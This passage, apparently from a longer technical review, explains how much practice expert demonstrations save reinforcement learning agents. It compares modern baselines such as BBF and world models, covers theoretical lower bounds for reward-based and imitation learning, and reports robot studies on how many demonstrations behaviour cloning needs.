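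*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best sample efficiency so far on HumanoidBench and the DeepMind Control Suite combined. Its agent reached the final score of BMPC, a strong method from 2025, with 57% fewer steps, a saving ratio of 2.3.

### Where the improvement came from

DQN already had a replay buffer, but it made only one update for every four steps. BBF makes eight updates per step, or 32 times as many. DQN could not simply have done the same, because it learns partly from its own predictions. The network estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows action a in state s, and training moves that estimate towards

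r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates makes the result too high on average. Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger of the two is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. The next update learns from the inflated number, and reusing the same data many times can compound the error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe an extreme case in which the network replays one rewarded step and keeps choosing the same action. The estimate then climbs towards r/(1 − γ), which for a single reward of 1 and γ = 0.99 is 100.

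Networks that make many updates also tend to overfit to their earliest experience. To counter this, every 40,000 updates BBF restarts its last layers from scratch, moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values, and relearns from the buffer. Its network is also much larger than DQN's and has the extra training task of predicting its own future internal representations, which provides feedback even when there is no reward. Size alone doesn't help, since BBF's IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72 when Feigenbaum and colleagues made its network about five times larger without other changes.

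The other main cause is the *learned world model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the present state and an action. The agent can practise on imagined experience, which uses computing but no environment steps. Small prediction errors add up over a long imagined sequence, so *WIMLE* trains several models and weights each imagined step by 1/(σ + 1), where σ measures how much their predictions disagree. EfficientZero V2 uses its model to plan. Before acting, it searches through a few dozen imagined states for the action with the best predicted return. It also trains its policy to imitate the actions this search finds, so the planner in effect provides the agent with expert demonstrations.

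### What happens to an old tenfold saving

Methods of 2017 such as DQfD, which adds demonstrations to DQN's replay buffer, competed with reward-trained agents of the same generation. Suppose one such method reached human level on the 26 Atari games with a tenth of Rainbow's steps. BBF needs at most a sixteenth. Against BBF the saving ratio would be

(1/16) / (1/10) = 0.63

or lower. The demonstrations that once saved nine-tenths of the practice would now go with a method that needs at least 1.6 times as much practice as one without them.

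This doesn't show that demonstrations have become useless, because the comparison gives the new algorithm to only one side. It helps to split the old ratio in two:

N(old baseline) / N(method) = [N(old baseline) / N(same algorithm without demonstrations)] × [N(same algorithm without demonstrations) / N(method)]

Comparing an agent that uses demonstrations with an older reward-trained baseline combines the gain from a better algorithm with the gain from demonstrations. If the old baseline needs 10 million steps, a modern reward-trained agent 2 million, and the same modern agent with demonstrations 1 million, the old baseline needs 10 times as many steps as the agent with demonstrations. The better algorithm accounts for a factor of 5 and the demonstrations for a factor of 2.

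The sample savings reported in older studies may be smaller against a current baseline, depending on what the demonstrations did. If they mainly helped a slow learner estimate values, replay and world models now provide much of the same benefit. If they showed the agent a reward it would otherwise never have found, a faster learner without demonstrations still has no reward to learn from. In Private Eye, BBF scored 40.5 points and EfficientZero V2 scored 99.8, compared with 69,571 for the human. The reward-trained baseline has hardly improved on that game, so an older saving there could still hold.

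### A fair baseline

Both sides of a comparison should share the underlying algorithm, including network size and updates per step, as well as the tuning budget and the number of random seeds. Bhatt and colleagues' study of demonstrations in ManiSkill breaks this rule in one respect. Its methods that put demonstrations in the replay buffer made five updates per step and used five value networks, while the others, including the SAC baseline, made one update and used two networks. The buffer methods learned fastest, but some of their lead may come from the extra updates and networks. The study lacks a control run of SAC with five updates per step, five value networks and no demonstrations.

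Comparisons across different algorithms can reverse the apparent effect of demonstrations. In Ahmed and colleagues' test on Pong, the language model's program scored +18 without a demonstration, while PoE-World, which builds a world model and plans with it, scored −17 with 650 steps of recorded human play. Because the algorithms also differed, this gap doesn't show that the recording did harm.

A reward-trained baseline can be too weak for a fair comparison even when it uses the same algorithm as the imitation method. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used PPO for both. On Walker2D, PPO averaged 536 points when trained on the true reward, while one imitation method built on PPO scored 645. The imitation method beat this baseline, but the demonstrations themselves scored 1,107 and came from a competent reward-trained agent.

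Arulkumaran and Lillrank tuned every imitation method with the same number of trial settings, a sensible way to equalise effort. Results from an untuned variant are weaker evidence. Feigenbaum and colleagues, for example, ran their enlarged BBF with settings chosen for the smaller network, so its poor score doesn't show how well a large network could do. Copying a baseline's score from another paper is also risky, since DreamerV3's Breakout score on Atari 100k is 31 in *EfficientZero V2* and 10 in *NASDAQ* (2026). Evers and colleagues relied largely on published result files and warned that one competitor had controlled a humanoid without hands, an easier version of the task.

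A *random seed* fixes the network's starting weights and the chance events of a run, and its effect can be large. AIRL's normalised scores on Walker2d had a standard deviation of 0.26 over ten seeds. The uncertainty of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it is 0.08 with ten seeds and 0.15 with three. Bhatt and colleagues used three seeds. If two methods varied as much as AIRL did, their averages over three seeds each would have to differ by about 0.4 for the difference to be convincing.

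These rules isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Someone choosing a method for a real task also needs to know how it compares with the best reward-trained agent available, whatever algorithm that agent uses. A paper can show both by running two baselines: its own algorithm without the demonstrations, and the strongest current agent on the same benchmark.

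## Estimating from theory how large the saving can be

A stronger baseline can overturn an experimental comparison of algorithms, but a mathematical lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. Theorists have used such bounds to prove that, on a task built for the purpose, an expert can cut the number of practice attempts required from about a hundred million to 19 or fewer. For more ordinary tasks, the guaranteed savings are much smaller or depend on an unrealistic number of demonstrations.

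### Searching half a million leaves

In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) analysed a task shaped like a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. It receives a reward only at the leaf, and that reward varies at random around an average that differs from leaf to leaf. A tree with K levels has S = 2ᴷ − 1 states. With 20 levels, there are 1,048,575 states, of which 524,288 are leaves, and each attempt takes 19 decisions.

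An agent that learns from reward alone has to try the leaves, because the reward at one leaf gives no information about the others. Suppose the rewards weren't random, and one leaf always gave a reward while the rest never did. An agent that never repeated a path would still need 262,144 attempts on average. A recording of an expert's path contains all 19 left-or-right choices, or 19 bits, which is exactly enough to identify one leaf among 524,288. The first failed attempt rules out a single leaf, which is worth about 0.000003 bits.

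Sun and colleagues measure the speed of learning by *regret*, the total amount by which the agent's attempts fall short of the best policy during training. If cᵢ is the expected cost of attempt i and c* the lowest achievable, the regret after n attempts is

R = (c₁ − c*) + (c₂ − c*) + … + (cₙ − c*)

They prove that for any reinforcement learning algorithm, some leaf costs make this at least a constant multiple of √(Sn). The proof treats each leaf as a slot machine and applies a known limit on how fast a gambler can find the best machine.

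If the expert reports exact future costs, the regret is at most of order ln S, however long training lasts. At every state the agent visits, the expert gives the cost of going left and the cost of going right, assuming perfect actions afterwards. One comparison at the root rules out half the tree. The next attempt shows which way to go at the second level, and after at most 19 attempts the agent knows the whole path.

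This expert provides much more than a recorded demonstration does, because it gives the future cost of actions it would never take, in states it would never enter. A search program can sometimes do that, but a person rarely can. A more realistic method is to put the agent in the state, make it take the action, and have the expert finish the task from there. This gives a noisy estimate of the future cost and requires resets and expert steps. With such estimates, the regret bound is of order ln S · √(n ln S). It still grows only slowly with the size of the tree, but it keeps growing with n because the agent can't safely discard half the tree after one noisy comparison.

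### Recordings without actions

A learner can also use demonstrations that don't show the expert's actions. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) considers recordings that show only the states the expert visited, as a video would. In a binary tree with H levels, a reinforcement learner that has made fewer than about 2ᴴ/ε² attempts has at most a two-thirds chance of producing a policy within ε of the best. Given one recording from an optimal expert, an agent can find the best path in a number of attempts proportional to H. At each level, it goes left and checks whether it has reached the next state in the recording. If it hasn't, the expert must have gone right.

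For a tree with 20 levels, costs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the results come to roughly the following:

| What the expert provides | Practice attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000,000 |
| Noisy estimates of future costs | 270,000 |
| Exact future costs | 19 or fewer |
| One recording of the states visited | 19 or fewer |
| One recording of states and actions | 0 |

The two large figures leave out constant factors, so only their rough size is meaningful. The small ones depend on a deterministic environment and an optimal expert. If a recorded path ended at the second-best leaf, the agent could match the expert immediately but would have to search for the best leaf as if it had no demonstration. The saving ratio in the tree is therefore very large for thresholds up to the expert's score and about 1 for higher thresholds.

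The 2019 paper also gives a guarantee for tasks other than the tree. Its algorithm, FAIL, learns the policy one time step at a time, trying to make the agent's next states indistinguishable from the expert's. If the classifiers that compare the states are rich enough, the number of attempts grows roughly as H⁵A/ε², where A is the number of actions. This growth is polynomial in the horizon, while the number of attempts needed to search the tree grows exponentially. In the 20-level tree, though, the formula gives 640 million attempts, which is more than the search takes. At 30 levels, it gives about 5 billion, compared with 100 billion for the search.

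### Good features do not remove the search

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) found in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that informative features don't, in general, make reward-based learning efficient. A robot, for example, sees joint angles and positions, so what it learns in one state helps it in similar ones. The tree's states have nothing in common, but that may not be the only reason the tree is hard.

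In a simple version of their argument, the agent has one feature, equal to +1 for going left and −1 for going right. The best policy is then very compact, with one sign for each of the 19 levels. But there are 524,288 ways to choose the signs, and the reward gives no information until all of them are right.

The full theorem holds even when the features separate the best action from the alternative by a clear margin, which would make an ordinary classification problem easy, and the agent knows in advance where every action leads. Any algorithm that reliably finds a policy whose return is within a quarter of the maximum possible return of the best policy's return needs at least about 2ᴴ attempts, where H is the horizon, or 2ᵈ if the number of features d is smaller than H. Behaviour cloning from an optimal expert needs a number of samples that grows only as a power of H and d.

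This agent already has a perfect model of the environment, so its only difficulty is finding the reward, and a learned world model would not help it. The results on Private Eye are consistent with this: agents with much better replay and planning still score almost nothing there.

Reward-based learning is efficient under some conditions. Du and colleagues cite an earlier result for deterministic tasks in which a linear function of the features exactly predicts the best achievable return after each action. An agent can solve such tasks from reward in a number of attempts that grows as a power of the horizon, so the exponential advantage of demonstrations disappears. But if the predictions are off by an amount of order √(H/d), some tasks again take exponentially many attempts.

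### Tasks with fewer states

The tree doubles in size with every level, but many tasks have far fewer states relative to their horizon, and the proven advantage is smaller for those tasks. For a task with S states, A actions and horizon H, Sun and colleagues (2017) bound the regret over n attempts at about H√(nS ln A) when estimates of future costs are noisy, treating the expert's own total cost as a constant. They compare this with about HS√(nHA) for a leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time. The ratio is roughly √(HAS), or 1,000 in a hypothetical task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 decisions. The number of attempts needed to reach a given average regret scales with the square of the regret bound, so the ratio in attempts is about a million.

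Most of that gap reflects a slow baseline. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) introduced an algorithm that gets within ε of the best policy after about SAH³/ε² attempts without an expert. The bound with the expert, converted to the same form and leaving out logarithms, is H²S/ε². The number of states cancels, so the ratio falls to AH, or 1,000 attempts without the expert for each one with it. Better baselines have also reduced the saving on Atari. Both ratios compare proven bounds for two particular algorithms, and such bounds are often pessimistic, so neither ratio shows that a gap of that size exists.

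Part of the advantage comes from how much feedback the agent gets on each decision. With a single decision, the agent learns from a reward only about the action it took, while the expert scores all A actions at once. This reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about A/ln A, or a little over four with ten actions.

Another limit applies if the expert supplies a policy to start from. *Policy finetuning* is reinforcement learning with a reference policy that is already fairly good. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) proves that on some tasks any algorithm for this problem needs at least about H³S · min(C*, A)/ε² attempts. C* measures how well the reference policy covers the best one. It is 2 if the reference reaches every situation, and takes the right action there, at least half as often as the best policy would. Learning without a reference policy takes SAH³/ε² attempts, so the largest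 possible saving on those tasks is a factor of A/C*. If C* = 2, the saving is at most fivefold with ten actions, and there is none with two.

The saving in the tree is vast even though the tree also has only two actions. The theorems are consistent because they concern different worst cases. In the tree, the best policy passes through only 20 of a million states, and a reference policy with C* = 2 would follow the entire best path in at least half its attempts. The limit on policy finetuning comes from tasks where even the best policy passes through a large share of the states and the agent has something to learn in each.

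### Cloning first, then learning from reward

Recordings are much easier to obtain than experts that can score every action. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) calculates what N ordinary demonstrations are worth to an agent that also receives the true reward. The agent first clones the expert by counting. For each state at each time step,

clone's probability of action a = (times the expert took a + 1) / (times the expert was there + A)

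If the expert visited a state nine times and always went left, a clone with two actions goes left in that state with probability 10/11. In states the expert never visited, the clone chooses at random.

The agent then practises, with a penalty for leaving the clone. It maximises

expected return − λ · KL(policy, clone)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's action probabilities depart from the clone's, added up over an attempt. The +1 in the counting formula matters here. Without it, the clone would give some actions a probability of zero, and trying one of them would incur an infinite penalty.

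The weight λ should be proportional to Nε/(SAH), so that more demonstrations make the agent trust the clone more. A heavier penalty speeds up learning, and the paper's algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/(λε) attempts. Substituting for λ gives

attempts ≈ H⁶S³A² / (Nε²)

Twice as many demonstrations therefore halve the practice. The paper presents this as a significant improvement on learning without demonstrations, which is true once N is large enough. To beat the bound of SAH³/ε² without demonstrations, it must satisfy

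N > H³S²A

A tiny task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 decisions would need 200,000 demonstrations, and the invented task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 decisions would need ten trillion. These numbers are probably much higher than necessary, because this was the first bound of its kind with demonstrations, while theorists have spent years tightening the bound without them. But the theorem doesn't show that a few dozen demonstrations will reduce the practice needed.

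An agent with that many demonstrations may not need to practise. If the expert is nearly optimal and always acts the same way in the same situation, about H²SA/ε demonstrations produce a clone within about ε of the best policy. In the tiny task, where returns run from 0 to 10, that is 20,000 demonstrations for ε = 0.1. This is a tenth of the number at which the bound on practice starts to improve on the baseline's. On these bounds, practising after cloning looks worthwhile only if ε is below 1/(HS), which is 0.01 in this task. The theorem is more useful when the expert is both inconsistent and less than optimal. The same number of demonstrations then guarantees only that the clone is within about √ε of the best policy, and the agent can use the reward to correct it.

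### Replacing the reward with preference labels

The same paper extends the method to tasks without a written reward. People label pairs of attempts that the clone generates, and the agent practises on a reward fitted to those labels, with the same penalty for deviating from the clone's behaviour. Because the clone generates all the pairs, people can label them in one batch before practice begins. Developers of language models often use a similar sequence.

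The agent needs practice of the same order as it would with the true reward, as other theoretical work on preferences would suggest. But the guarantee also requires at least about H²SA/ε demonstrations and ζSA/ε labels, and ζ can be very large. It is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve that converts a difference in return into the probability of a choice. On the usual S-shaped curve, the slope is smallest where the returns differ most. If each decision can earn up to 1 point, two attempts can differ by H points, and ζ is then about eᴴ. For 10 decisions that is 22,000, so the tiny task would need 4.4 million labels. If no two attempts could differ by more than 1 point, ζ would be about 5.

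When one attempt is much better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so the label no longer shows how large the difference is. Learning from preferences can therefore take no more practice than learning from reward and still require an impractical number of judgements.

The condition on demonstrations also limits what the labels can add. It requires enough demonstrations that, if the expert were consistent and near-optimal, the clone would be good enough without the labels. As in the version with rewards, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the expert is both inconsistent and less than optimal.

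### Minimum numbers of demonstrations and attempts

In adversarial imitation, the agent practises but never sees the reward, so it can have too few demonstrations or too little practice. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) gives a guarantee with a separate error for each. For tasks described by d features, about H⁴d³/ε² practice attempts keep the error from limited practice below ε, and about H²d/ε² demonstrations keep the error from limited demonstrations below ε. The final shortfall is at most the sum of the two errors, so under this guarantee no amount of practice compensates for too few demonstrations.

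Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, investigated whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid these costs. They constructed tasks with two unknowns, one in the reward and one in how the environment responds to the agent's first action. Demonstrations mainly help with the reward and practice with the environment. For returns between 0 and 1, any imitation algorithm that gets within ε of the expert at least half the time needs at least about

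σ²/ε² demonstrations and σ² (log M)² e⁻ᴺ/ε² practice attempts

Here σ² is the largest variance of the return, M is the number of environment models the agent considers possible, and N is the number of demonstrations.

The factor e⁻ᴺ makes the second requirement shrink very fast. With σ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, the first requirement is about 4,000 demonstrations, which reduces the second to almost zero. The full theorem includes another term that shrinks more slowly, at a rate that depends on M, so an agent with many possible models may still need practice. That term also vanishes with enough demonstrations, as it must, because behaviour cloning uses no practice.

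The agent still needs to practise if the recordings omit the expert's actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) covers that case for tasks with discounted returns. Li and colleagues report that its lower bound on interaction is d/((1 − γ)²ε²) and that its algorithm needs d³/((1 − γ)^4.5 ε²). With d = 10 features and γ = 0.99, these differ by a factor of ten million, so the theory establishes that such an agent has to practise but barely constrains how much.

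Li and colleagues compare guarantees for cloning and adversarial imitation when the expert always acts the same way but the environment responds at random. The number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε in a known guarantee for cloning and as 1/ε² in their own for adversarial imitation. At ε = 0.01, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000, before other factors. Cloning only has to learn the expert's action in each state, while adversarial imitation has to estimate how often the expert ends up in each state, which is hard to do from a few recordings when the environment is random. However, the number of demonstrations needed also depends on how many reward functions are plausible for adversarial imitation, and on how many policies are plausible for cloning, so a task with a simple goal and a complicated solution favours adversarial imitation.

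Demonstrations alone don't remove an agent's need to explore. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains an agent on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the traditional version can take a number of interactions exponential in the horizon, because training on the inferred reward is a full reinforcement learning problem. Starting the agent's practice from states in the demonstrations reduces that number to a power of the horizon in each round of training.

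That remedy requires resets, which are often impractical on a physical robot. Adding the expert's data to the replay buffer is easier but doesn't solve the problem. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even if the inferred reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, a standard algorithm will still try every other path in the tree to find out that it is worse. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) also relaxes the goal. Its agent trains on a mixture of expert and new data and only has to do as well as the expert, so it doesn't have to establish that every other path is worse.

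### Which tasks should show a large saving

A worst-case theorem shows that a hard task exists, and that task can be designed for the proof. For example, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves a lower bound for learners that have only recordings. A learner could succeed at its basic task by memorising one of the expert's actions, so the proof strings several copies of the task together to prevent this. A real task is unlikely to match this construction exactly, so applying the theory to one requires checking whether it shares the properties that make the proofs work.

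The most important of these is a reward that gives no partial credit. If every correct turn in the tree earned a small bonus, an agent that followed the bonuses would find the best leaf within 19 attempts, so a demonstration could save at most 19. In the door task, an agent moving at random needs about a billion attempts for a first success with a sparse reward. With a hint for each stage, it needs about a thousand attempts per stage, or a few thousand in all. Theory therefore predicts that demonstrations save many attempts compared with a sparse-reward baseline, but far fewer compared with a shaped-reward baseline.

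The saving also depends on how small a part of the task the expert passes through. In a deterministic tree, one recording covers the whole of the best path. If chance decided every second turn, even a perfect expert could follow about 500 different paths, and one recording would show only one of them. A door that appears in a different position each time causes some of the same difficulty, although a network that generalises well can treat many positions as variations of one.

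The saving grows with the number of actions, because each reward then rules out a smaller share of the possibilities. A long horizon makes learning from reward harder, but it also gives a cloned policy more time to drift from the expert's behavior. The expert's quality limits the saving, since the largest savings all assume that the expert is optimal or that the learner doesn't need to outscore the expert.

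Sun and colleagues tested their 2017 algorithm on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. An untrained network is unlikely to collect any reward within 200 decisions, so the task resembles the tree. The baseline policy gradient methods failed to improve at all in 6 runs out of 10. The agent that was given an expert's estimates of future reward learned quickly and finished 5.8% above the expert. This fits the prediction, but the estimates came from a DQN that had trained on the reward, and the comparison doesn't count that training.

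## Copying the expert without practice

Since behaviour cloning takes no environment steps, its efficiency depends on how many demonstrations it needs and how well the clone performs. For a long time, theory suggested that the number of demonstrations needed grows very quickly with the length of the task. More recent proofs give a much smaller number, but under conditions that robots often don't meet.

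### The classical bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the classical calculation. The learner chooses from a set Π of policies that includes the expert's own, and picks one that fits n demonstrations. Its error rate ε is the share of decisions on which it would still disagree with the expert, in the situations the expert visits. This is at most about

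ε ≈ log |Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. For a neural network, log |Π| stands for the complexity of the policies it can represent.

Here n counts demonstrations, however many decisions each contains, because the decisions within one demonstration are related. Suppose that each demonstration involves one door, and that one door in a hundred opens to the left. Fifty demonstrations may well include no left-opening door, even if each lasts an hour, and the clone may then get every decision wrong when it encounters one.

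In the worst case of drift, a single mistake forfeits the whole reward R. With H decisions per attempt, that gives

shortfall ≤ R × Hε ≈ RH log |Π| / n

When each decision can earn up to one point, R equals H and the shortfall grows with the square of the horizon. For example, if log |Π| = 10 (about 22,000 policies) and a task has 100 decisions, getting within 10 points of the expert would take 100 × 100 × 10 / 10 = 10,000 demonstrations. With 200 decisions, it would take 40,000.

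### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

DAgger reduces this bound when mistakes are cheap to repair. Its ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. To bound the cost, Ross and colleagues replace the expert with the learner one decision at a time and add up the changes. A replacement matters only if the two would act differently. It then costs at most u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The sum is

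extra cost ≤ u × Hε

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, if each mistake loses at most 3 points, the total loss is at most 0.3 points, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. If a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person provided the steering and the kart could fall off the track. The clone kept falling off, and extra laps from the person didn't help because they were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labelled images each, the kart never fell off. That is about 50 minutes of steering at five decisions a second. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the learner ended up next to the obstacles, and the expert supplied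 the right action there.

### Counting attempts instead of decisions

The classical calculation combines two worst cases that don't occur together. Suppose the clone gets every decision wrong on left-opening doors, which are one door in a hundred, and every other decision right. Its error rate is 1% and it loses at most 1% of the reward, but the formula multiplies this loss by 100. Now suppose the clone makes one wrong decision in every attempt of 100 decisions. Its error rate is again 1%, and every attempt might fail. But this mistake would conflict with every demonstration, so the learner would have corrected it after seeing one or two.

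Foster and colleagues therefore count the attempts in which the clone departs from the expert at least once. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

There is no separate factor of H. Leaving out constants, the task with 100 decisions now needs 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000.

The proof concerns clones trained with the *logarithmic loss*, the sum of log(1/p) over all demonstrated decisions, where p is the probability the clone assigns to the expert's action. Over one demonstration, this sum depends on the probability of the expert's entire sequence of actions. A clone that assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 100 correct actions assigns only 0.37 to the whole sequence, so the loss penalises small shortfalls in probability that add up over a long task.

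The result also requires a deterministic expert, one that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that uses one policy at every time step. The number of demonstrations then doesn't depend on the horizon if the total reward is fixed, say 1 for opening the door, and grows linearly with the horizon if every decision can earn a point. If the learner has a separate policy for each time step, log |Π| also grows with H, which brings back the quadratic growth.

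Under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections does not help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every imitation algorithm falls short of the expert by at least a constant times H/n. This holds even if the algorithm can question the expert throughout and each mistake lowers the score by only one point. Interaction can still help in some cases, such as when the learner has a separate policy for each time step.

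An expert who varies its actions is harder to copy, because the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In the running example, getting within 1% of the available reward would take about 100,000 demonstrations, compared with 1,000 from a deterministic expert. Interaction doesn't remove the need for these extra demonstrations in general either.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, the simulated walking robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of an attempt from 50 to 500 decisions and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was always 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall hardly changed with length in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from. The shortfall grew with length in a third test, where a small language model had to close a series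 of brackets in the right order, but longer versions of that task also need a more complex policy.

Each clone had the same network architecture as its expert, and the experts in Walker2d and BeamRider were deterministic. These experiments confirm the theorem where its conditions hold, but they don't show how often practical tasks meet those conditions. The racing game probably didn't, because its learner steered by a weighted sum of pixel colours, which is unlikely to match a person's steering however many laps it is trained on.

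### When the learner cannot represent the expert's policy

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, co-written by Foster, changes this assumption. The earlier theorem requires the learner's set of policies to contain the expert's policy, while the new one requires only that the learner's set of value functions contain the expert's value function, Q(s, a). This function gives the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as the expert would.

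This can be a much weaker requirement. Suppose an expert opens some doors with the left hand and others with the right, depending on the pattern of the wallpaper. A clone has to learn the wallpaper rule, while the value function only has to record that both hands work.

The paper's algorithm, OVI, learns one time step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far up to that step and asks the expert what to do there. It then picks the value function in its set that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's, shifts the learner towards actions with high values under that function, and repeats. The number of expert queries it needs depends on the complexity of the value functions, not the complexity of the expert's policy. Learners that have only recordings can't match this in general. By the paper's lower bound, on some tasks with two decisions and two candidate value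 functions, they need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

For 10 decisions, a total reward of at most 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, OVI's guarantee requires about a billion queries before logarithmic factors, although a variant reduces this to about 100,000. The experiments used far fewer. On four simple control tasks, the experts were networks with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. The learners received either 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of labels. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the learners' networks shrank, while a simplified version of OVI did well even with 2 units. DAgger's decline suggests that access to the expert isn't enough, since DAgger still trains the learner to copy the expert's actions.

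Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, found that on some tasks, a learner that can't match the expert never catches up with the best policy in its set if it tries a single policy in each round. Mixing several policies solves this, and the learner then needs a number of expert labels proportional to 1/ε² to reduce its average regret to ε.

### Continuous actions

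With continuous actions such as joint angles, the horizon-free result can fail for a different reason. It depends on how many attempts include any departure from the expert, and turning a joint by 10.01 degrees when the expert turns it by 10 is a departure. The clone will make one that small in practically every attempt.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such tiny errors can do harm even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. On some tasks in such systems, any clone whose actions vary smoothly with the state and involve no randomness makes errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. If an error grew by 10% per step, a hundredth of a millimetre would become about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

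The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, so it can't copy the corrections safely. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to smaller errors in the long run than any learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that *action chunking* can help. The policy commits to several actions at once, so it reacts less often to its own errors. A *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a plausible action, can help too. Plain cloning can also work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied demonstrations because changing the learning procedure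 alone can't prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this growth in the worst case.

The clones' shortfall doesn't always grow exponentially. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues saw no growth up to 500 decisions.

### How many demonstrations robots have needed

The bounds differ so much that measured success rates are a better guide for a particular kind of robot. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, taught a low-cost arm to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. In a test in *SuperSuit* (2026), people taught a robot to stack crates by operating it remotely. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a robot hand had to turn a parcel and insert it.

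| Task | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ball into basket (Cowling) | 12, 100 | 3%, 93% |
| Stacking crates (*SuperSuit*) | 10, 60, 110, 210, 410 | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 75% |
| Inserting a parcel (*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*) | 50, 100, 297 | 27%, 44%, 100% |

A few hundred demonstrations were enough for reliable success on two of these tasks, but at the recording speed in *SuperSuit*, 410 crate demonstrations take about 31 hours. None of these results includes a reward-trained baseline, so they don't show how much practice the demonstrations saved.

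The figures for the ball come from ACT, a policy that was trained from scratch and commits to 100 actions at a time, or about three seconds of movement. A robot model called π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations, not counting the other data it had already trained on.

More demonstrations don't always help. At double speed, the parcel policies trained on more data did not succeed more consistently, although the expert still succeeded in 84% of attempts. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) compared three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks and found that success fell as the number of demonstrations grew for several combinations of policy and task. The paper suggests that larger sets also contain more varied movements, which can be harder to learn from.

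High precision is especially expensive. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole, using about 200 to 2,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert. The failure rate fell roughly as a power of the number of demonstrations N:

failure rate ∝ Nᵃ

With 10 mm of clearance, the exponent a was −0.72, so halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 mm, a was −0.19, and halving the failure rate takes about 38 times as many. Each point on these curves comes from a single training run, so the exponents are approximate. A wrist camera made tighter fits possible and may well cost less than collecting 38 times as many demonstrations.

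### Human and machine demonstrators

The robomimic benchmark shows the demonstrators' effect more directly. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 200 demonstrations per task from one skilled operator and 300 from six people of mixed ability. They compared a plain clone, which acts only on the present state, with one that also has a memory of earlier states.

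| Simulated task | Plain clone, one skilled person | Plain clone, six people | Clone with memory, one skilled person | Clone with memory, six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

The larger set never gave better results. Memory helped a lot on the long hammer task, probably because a person's next movement depends on what they have just done as well as what they see. All these figures are the best success rates during training, so finding them required testing the policy in the simulator.

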